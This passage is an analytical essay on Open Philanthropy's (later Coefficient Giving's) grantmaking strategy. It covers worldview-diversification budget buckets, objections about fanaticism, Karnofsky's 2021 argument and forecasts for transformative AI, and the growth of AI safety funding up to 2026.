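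Karnofsky listed practical benefits as well. Staff with experience in several causes could respond if the foundation changed its mind, and could help donors with other values. Spreading the money would also make at least one success more likely. He wrote that the foundation would often fund a cause while thinking it "more likely than not" that it would have no impact, and gave AI risk as an example. If ten unrelated causes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65%. Funding other causes therefore reduces the risk created by AI grants tending to fail together. Karnofsky thought the benefit was limited, because the foundation was making few bets and had chosen them all by similar reasoning.

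He did not recommend the policy to someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, or to anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest. A small donor can't exhaust the good opportunities in a cause, so diminishing returns hardly matter. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave up little by following the policy, because it had enough money for every grant that looked strong by the standards of its own cause and reasonably likely to compete with grants in other causes.

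### Separate buckets

The foundation expected to give away far more in later years, and in early 2018 Karnofsky set out a plan for dividing its capital into "buckets". Staff would compare each grant with others in the same bucket and would no longer use one standard for everything. Three worldviews stood out. Longtermism holds that effects on the long-run future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. The other two prioritized nearer-term benefits, either for people alone or for animals as well.

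Karnofsky expected to recommend at least 50% of all capital for long-term causes and about 10% for "straightforward charity", such as GiveWell's recommended charities. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year, and some of those grants could also serve other buckets. He expected a substantial sum for farm animals but gave no percentage. The funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

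Half is a large share, but much less than multiplying probability by value would have given. Karnofsky thought there was a more than 10% chance that he would one day value preventing extinction a trillion times as highly as a count of present lives implies. Even a 10% chance makes preventing extinction worth 100 billion times as much in expectation, yet near-term causes could still receive up to half the money. He also accepted that the case for reducing catastrophic risks did not have to depend on longtermism.

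To set the shares, staff would consider how plausible each worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and "fairness agreements", the deals that supporters of different worldviews might have made before they knew the facts. For example, longtermists might get more money if the risk of civilisational collapse turned out to be high, and less if it turned out to be low. Karnofsky also wanted to fund rare opportunities that were outstanding by one worldview's standards and cost another worldview little. He imagined a $1 million treatment for a rare disease that improved two million years of human life. He would favour it even if campaigns for hens scored more than twice as high at the foundation's usual exchange rate between chickens and people.

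Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, discussed the plan in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She suggested allocating perhaps a quarter of the money by fairness agreements. Applying these agreements requires deciding what the imagined parties would have expected, but nobody knows how many animals on factory farms, or how many stars within reach of future people, would have surprised them.

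Cotra doubted that diminishing returns gave a longtermist any reason to fund near-term causes. If the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present, even a small chance of improving it looks better than helping people now, and a longtermist can always save the money and wait. In her view, diminishing returns explain why longtermists fund protection against pandemics as well as work on AI. Karnofsky's own figures support her, since even a 10,000-fold advantage for one worldview leaves almost nothing for the others.

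Cotra used the image of a train to "crazy town" to explain the disagreement among staff. Near-termists get off before the stop where reducing the risk of extinction becomes the only thing that matters. Cotra had stayed on that far, but then she studied some of the later stops. One was the simulation argument, which holds that a vast future civilisation might run many simulations of worlds like ours, in which case we are probably in one. If it spent 0.1% of its resources on them, Cotra said, the future would be at most 1,000 times as valuable as the present. She also thought that longtermists bargaining at the beginning of time would have traded away their influence in almost every possible universe to gain more in the largest.

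Cotra abandoned the project without a firm conclusion. She still expected to spend most of her effort on existential risk, but she had more sympathy for people who had stopped one step earlier in the chain of argument. She gives no rule for where to stop. Her account does weaken the charge that near-termists are simply less rigorous, because she was a committed longtermist and had also declined to follow an argument she could not refute.

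By then, Cotra told 80,000 Hours, the foundation was moving towards perhaps 10 or 20 smaller buckets. Staff would estimate the cost-effectiveness of each and also consider drawbacks such as poor feedback, the risk of self-delusion and a resemblance to Pascal's mugging. They would accept more of these drawbacks where the estimated returns were higher. Under the three large buckets, a 50% share limits how much money depends on longtermist reasoning, but a grantmaker could still spend that whole half on projects with a tiny chance of success. With smaller buckets, staff can treat vaccine manufacturing differently from bunkers.

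### Arbitrary shares and missed trades

The most obvious objection is that the shares are arbitrary. Karnofsky himself called an equal split between two worldviews "blunt and unprincipled". He defended 10% for straightforward charity by saying that less than 1% would be clearly too small and more than 50% clearly too large. The foundation also has to decide which worldviews deserve a share. Cotra said it excluded the idea that charity starts at home, but she could imagine it admitting a worldview centred on economic growth.

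However, mistakes in dividing the money may do fairly little harm. Karnofsky's rough intuition was that ten times the money does twice the good. If so, halving a cause's budget loses only about 19% of the good it does. A longtermist who accepts half the money therefore gives up about a fifth of what the whole budget could achieve, and leaves the other half for everyone else. The loss would approach 50% if returns diminished much more slowly.

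Nuño Sempere (2023), a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, argued in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed shares also lead to inconsistent trade-offs. He pointed out that a funder's choices imply how much it values one cause relative to another. If the quality of opportunities changes from year to year but the budgets don't, those implied values change too.

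Suppose an extra $1 million buys 10 units of health or 2 units of animal welfare this year, and 2 units of health or 10 units of animal welfare next year. A funder that gives each cause $1 million in both years gets 12 units of each. If it instead gives all $2 million to health this year and all $2 million to animal welfare next year, it gets 20 units of each (ignoring diminishing returns), which is better for both causes.

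The 2018 plan partly addresses this, because it allowed deals between worldviews and let money in each bucket be saved for later. In the example, saving this year's animal money until next year yields 20 units of animal welfare without taking anything from health. Sempere acknowledged that trading could fix the flaw, but he considered it a hack. He preferred to estimate the relative value of each cause and apply those values consistently, though he said such estimates were still very rudimentary for longtermist causes. His approach would also bring back the original danger if the estimate for one cause were enormous, because that cause would then get nearly all the money.

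### The costs of avoiding fanaticism

Some philosophers argue that every way of avoiding fanaticism has unacceptable consequences of its own. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each later trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving the night.

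We can respond in three ways. We can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. We can hold that at some point no increase in the payoff justifies even a slightly lower probability, which they call timidity. Or we can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

Timidity can have implausible implications in particular cases, even though it can seem like common sense. Suppose a rescue has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Changing it to save 10,000 looks clearly better, even if the change adds a 1% chance of a fault that reduces the number saved to 999. After 1,000 such changes, the rescue saves 10^1003 lives if it works and nobody if the fault occurs. The overall chance of success has fallen only from 10% to 9.9%, but a timid theory may imply that the final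 rescue is no better than the original. Timidity can also make the value of creating lives here depend on how many lives exist in galaxies we can never affect. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, raises a similar problem about events in ancient Egypt and concludes that avoiding fanaticism is worse than it looks.

Fixed budgets have a similar oddity. Once the long-term bucket is empty, a long-term project can't get money from another bucket, however large its payoff, unless the foundation makes an exception. But these arguments don't show that a funder should be fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas find recklessness implausible too, partly because it leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite one. Real grants also don't involve payoffs that can grow without limit, so a funder may reasonably accept a rule that fails in such cases.

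Their paper also gives a reason to keep the buckets separate. If a funder maximises expected utility across all the theories it considers possible, even slight confidence in a reckless theory makes the funder reckless too, because a large enough payoff can always make up for the low probability. Giving fanaticism only a small probability of being correct therefore doesn't contain it. Open Philanthropy's buckets avoid this problem only as long as its funders don't let the shares grow in full proportion to the stakes.

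## The 2021 argument that transformative AI is likely, and the growth in AI grants

Separate budgets limit how much a funder can spend on the basis of an argument about enormous stakes. In 2021 Karnofsky defended the AI work differently, by arguing that the chances weren't small. In *The "most important century" blog post series*, on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that this could be the most important century ever for humanity, because advanced AI could greatly speed up science and technology.

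The foundation was already acting on this belief. Karnofsky told the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions about money and talent based on informal conversations, whiteboards and Google Docs, which sceptics could not examine. Staff had therefore spent about two years writing technical reports, which the essays combined into one argument.

### From automated research to a lasting civilisation

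The argument starts with AI that can do everything people do to advance science and technology. Karnofsky called it PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. Human brains already do this work, and they are small and take few resources to make, so he saw no reason why a machine couldn't do it too. Unlike a scientist, a program can be copied and run faster.

For most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. Karnofsky's illustration starts with eight units of food and eight ideas. If each idea raises output by half, the food supply grows to 8 × 1.5^8, or about 205 units, which can feed 205 people with 205 ideas. This loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI could restore it, because extra resources would pay for more AI systems,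 which would produce more ideas. In standard growth models, fully automating innovation sends productivity to infinity this century. Physical limits rule that out, but Karnofsky thought that 100,000 years of progress might happen in ten.

Many economists doubt this step. The richest economies have grown by about 2% a year for over a century, with no visible jump from electricity, television or computers. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that people who expect slow change rely on that record, while those who expect explosive growth look at the past 10,000 years, over which growth has accelerated. Her interviewer said informed estimates of AI's peak effect ranged from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth to more than 1,000% a year. Much depends on whether AI and robots can do all the work of making more AI and robots, because a single slow step that still needs people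 would limit the whole process.

Karnofsky then imagined that such rapid progress could produce "digital people", conscious minds that exist as software and live in virtual environments. Rulers could use those environments to make their power permanent, or the inhabitants could live without disease or poverty. Either way, such a civilisation could spread across the galaxy and last a very long time, and the people who shaped the transition might determine its values. This part of the argument draws on longtermism, which the 2016 case didn't strictly need.

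Karnofsky acknowledged that this view sounded wild, but argued that every view of humanity's future is wild. He calculated that the economy can't keep growing at its present rate for more than about 8,200 years. At 2% a year, it would then be about 10^70 times its present size, and the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms to sustain that. If growth slows for good, we are living through the fastest growth there will ever be. If people settle the galaxy, even 100,000 years from now, we are among the first of a vast number of people.

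This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects the thesis only because it makes our time special. But it doesn't single out this century, since 100,000 years contain a thousand centuries. Karnofsky acknowledged that if civilisation lasts for billions of years, a century picked at random has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important. His case for this century therefore rests on forecasts of AI.

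### The forecasts and their sources

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He drew on a survey of AI researchers and two of the foundation's reports, among other work.

| Source | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
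| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | over 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two-thirds |

The survey asked about "human-level machine intelligence". A minority of the researchers answered a slightly different question and gave much later dates, which suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

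For the biological anchors report, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do. She then estimated when a developer could afford it. In 2021, no model was 1% as big as a brain, measured by the computations it performed. She projected that by 2100 a developer could afford as many computations as all the animal brains in history have performed. The method assumes that developers will find a way to turn that computation into ability.

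Tom Davidson, another analyst at the foundation, left such details out of his report on semi-informative priors. He considered only how long people had been trying to build transformative AI, with how many researchers and how much computation, and that they hadn't yet succeeded. Because the field dates only from 1956 and investment was rising fast, this record was weak evidence against their succeeding soon.

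The three sources give roughly similar probabilities for 2036 but very different ones for 2100. You need few assumptions to get a probability near 10% by 2036, but to conclude that transformative AI is more likely than not this century, you have to trust the researchers' guesses or the comparison with brains. Karnofsky used Davidson's lower figures mainly to argue that the claim didn't face an especially high burden of proof. He also cited a projection from economic history that implied explosive growth (more than 30% a year) between 2043 and 2065.

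The 2036 figure had barely changed since 2016, when Karnofsky put it at 10% or more. If the original 10% had been spread evenly over 20 years, five years without transformative AI would have reduced it to about 8%, so he had revised it upwards slightly at most. The 2021 argument added a longer horizon and evidence that outsiders could check. In 2016 the estimate had depended on an unpublished list and the judgment of six people. By 2021 machine learning researchers had reviewed Cotra's report, economists had reviewed a report on explosive growth, and specialists in probability had reviewed Davidson's priors.

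Open Philanthropy had commissioned those reviews, and it had produced many of the reports while Karnofsky was its co-chief executive. Some reviewers disagreed on significant points, though he thought none had shown that the reports contradicted a clear consensus. Two of the pieces he relied on, including the projection of economic history, had no outside review. Still, critics could now dispute specific assumptions, which had hardly been possible before.

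### What a higher probability changes

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the foundation thought there was "a really good chance" that this was the most important century. Elsewhere he put the chance at 15–30%. He told 80,000 Hours that some people might think much of the argument would still follow if the chance were only 0.1%, but he wasn't sure that it would.

Karnofsky was more definite in a 2022 email to the economist Tyler Cowen, which Marginal Revolution published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. He couldn't see how anyone could put the chance of transformative AI this century much below one in three. He argued that transformative AI was at least half as likely as a nuclear war and, if it happened, at least ten times as likely as the average nuclear war to affect the very long run. On those figures, AI is at least five times as likely as nuclear war to have such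 effects.

These are ordinary probabilities, so the comparison with Pascal's mugging no longer fits the arrival of AI. It may still fit the grants, which also depend on the chance that AI leads to catastrophe and the chance that the grant prevents it. The table keeps the earlier illustrative values for these, 10% and 1%, and varies only the chance that AI arrives. The last column shows the chance of changing the outcome that a $30 million grant needs to match a safe grant that saves one life per $2,000, counting only the 7.4 billion people alive in 2016.

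| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Chance that the grant prevents a catastrophe | Chance of changing the outcome needed to match the safe grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 49,000 |

If the chance of transformative AI is 0.1%, a grant with a 1% chance of changing the outcome is worth less than the safe grant, unless you also count future generations. Karnofsky's doubts about that figure were therefore reasonable even on a simple expected-value calculation. At 50%, the grant easily beats the safe one. But even certainty that transformative AI will arrive would make the grant only ten times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as it was under the 2016 figure, and it wouldn't help us tell whether the grant's chance of changing the outcome is 1% or 0.001%.

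The longer horizon may even lower that last probability. Karnofsky's 2016 argument that present research would stay relevant assumed that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, but most of the 50% probability he gave to its arrival by 2060 was for dates after that period.

### Too speculative, or too cautious

Critics of the series complained that Karnofsky never said what makes one century more important than another, so nobody could test the claim in its title. Some also thought he made readers less skeptical by repeatedly calling his own thesis wild. He had said he would still believe the general idea if the title turned out to be wrong, which made the thesis harder to refute.

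The complaint about definitions is fair, and it also applies to the forecasts. In 2016 Karnofsky had defined transformative AI partly by the share of jobs and wages it could take over. By 2021 he defined it as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". The forecasts he cited were for different things, but he presented them as one set of probabilities. He replied that they all concerned something at least as capable as PASTA, so they should if anything understate the chances of PASTA. The vague title matters less for the grants than the forecasts do, because the forecasts at least have dates.

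Karnofsky also conceded that no expert consensus supported him. No field of experts studied the question, and he thought leaving it to AI researchers would be a mistake, like leaving climate forecasts to companies that make solar panels or extract oil. He gave three reasons for acting anyway. Waiting decades for a field to form could be disastrous if transformative AI arrived first. If the argument had a fatal flaw, wider attention was the best way to find it. A funder that always demanded consensus would never be early to an important problem, so some risk of self-delusion was worth accepting.

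The second reason justifies publishing the argument, which costs little, but not spending hundreds of millions of dollars because of it. The other two reasons do support spending. They also resemble the case for hits-based giving and share its weakness. A funder that accepts some risk of fooling itself still needs a way to notice when it has.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the opposite complaint in December 2025. He said that the foundation had expected AI too late and put the chance of ruin too low, and that it had based its funding on these beliefs. One of his examples was Cotra's 2020 estimate, which put the median date for transformative AI about 30 years away. Another was a report in which Joe Carlsmith, also at the foundation, multiplied the probabilities of several steps and put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky regards that method as a fallacy,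 because someone who guesses a little low at each step ends up far too low. The same warning applies to multiplying the three probabilities behind a grant.

Defenders replied that many staff had expected AI sooner, and thought it more dangerous, than those reports implied. They believed that most of the safety money had gone to work aimed at those earlier, more dangerous scenarios. Open Philanthropy also denied having any "institutional view" on AI, since its staff often disagreed. Yudkowsky had said in advance that tolerance of dissent wouldn't satisfy him, and that he wanted evidence that the dissenters had controlled substantial funding or publicity. Outsiders can't easily tell which beliefs motivated a given grant.

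Yudkowsky has a point about timing. Cotra now expects AI that outperforms the best human experts at any task they can do remotely, probably in the early 2030s. That is a different milestone from the one in her 2020 report, but it implies much faster progress. Even so, her report was bolder than most outside opinion. In it, she predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025, whereas in 2022 forecasters with strong records expected the largest run in 2050 to cost only $300 million. If Yudkowsky is right, the foundation gave too little weight to a large risk, which is the opposite of fanaticism.

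### The evidence by 2026

Recent measurements make the 2021 figure for 2036 look low. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Berger wrote in March 2026 that this measure appeared to be rising faster than before, and that METR was struggling to continue it because it was running out of tasks that the models couldn't do. New models were also reaching benchmarks much sooner than most specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted.

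AI's success on tests doesn't always carry over to ordinary work. In an earlier METR trial that Cotra described to 80,000 Hours, software developers who could use AI finished their tasks more slowly than those who couldn't, though she didn't expect this to last.

Overall, the evidence fits a probability well above 10% by 2036 better than it fits the 8% from Davidson's priors. It doesn't settle the dispute about growth, because a model can finish long software tasks even if no one has automated factories or laboratories.

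Berger had once doubted that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He now wrote that people with short timelines had been much more accurate than he had. For several years he had half expected AI progress to slow, but it had not.

### Where the money went

AI safety was a tiny field when the foundation made it a priority. The whole field spent about $9 million in 2017, and effective altruist donors gave about $40 million in 2019, according to estimates from those years. The foundation's technical safety grants peaked in 2022 and then fell. They grew again in 2025, when Berger reported that they had risen from $46 million to $157 million in a year.

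Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives broader totals that cover technical safety, security and efforts to bring people into the field.

| Year | AI commitments | All giving | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | about $650 million | about a quarter |
| 2025 | $351 million | over $1 billion | about a third |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion | about $2 billion | about half |

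The 2024 total is inferred from Berger's statement that giving grew by more than 50% in 2025, and the 2026 total comes from Smith. The shares are rough because some commitments cover several years of spending.

The timing suggests that the 2021 argument didn't cause the growth by itself. Technical grants fell after the essays appeared, and rose when AI improved and staff saw more research worth funding. As late as March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

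The foundation's justification has also changed. Berger told Smith that the original reasoning was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Coefficient Giving now says that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years and that the world isn't ready. It also expects new donors to bring far more money, and wants organisations to expand in time to use it well. It thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer to arrive. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start new safety initiatives, argues that important work is neglected, citing "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". These are good reasons to act soon if the work is effective, but they don't include an estimate of how much a grant reduces the risk.

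The largest AI safety grant so far is worth up to $160 million, nearly as much as the foundation's AI commitments for all of 2024. Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it would receive $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. It will use AI to speed up rigorous research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It will also look for evidence that alignment is hard, so the grant could produce something useful even if the main project fails.

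At one life per $2,000, that grant has to save 80,000 lives in expectation. With a 50% chance of transformative AI, a 10% chance that it would be catastrophic and about 8.2 billion people alive, the grant needs roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. A large, well-staffed research group could plausibly have that chance, but nobody has measured it.

Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Another recipient, an institute meant to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, got approval for $10 million in 12 days. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Speed matters if transformative AI is close, but fewer people now have the chance to catch a mistake, and the foundation's safeguards against insularity depended on staff questioning one another.

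The new money also raises a problem of independence. Stan argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that outside scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on their valuations, because much of the expected money would come from their shareholders. Anthropic then went public in November, the Associated Press reported. A fall in AI shares could now cut safety budgets, and researchers may hesitate to criticise the companies that made their donors rich.

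AI has not displaced the foundation's older causes. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that the foundation and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion for an expanded malaria programme. That averages $1.5 billion a year, more than the roughly $1 billion the foundation expected to commit to AI in 2026. In 2018 Karnofsky had planned to put only about 10% of all capital into "straightforward charity" of this kind.

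The foundation's heavy spending on bed nets is only weak evidence that it doesn't let the size of the future decide everything. Reid's explanation was mostly that other donors will soon fund similar programmes, so saving a life costs less now than it will later. The AI programme also couldn't easily have used the money, because a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its growth, according to Coefficient Giving. The division of money would be stronger evidence of restraint if the AI team could put another $1.5 billion a year to good use.
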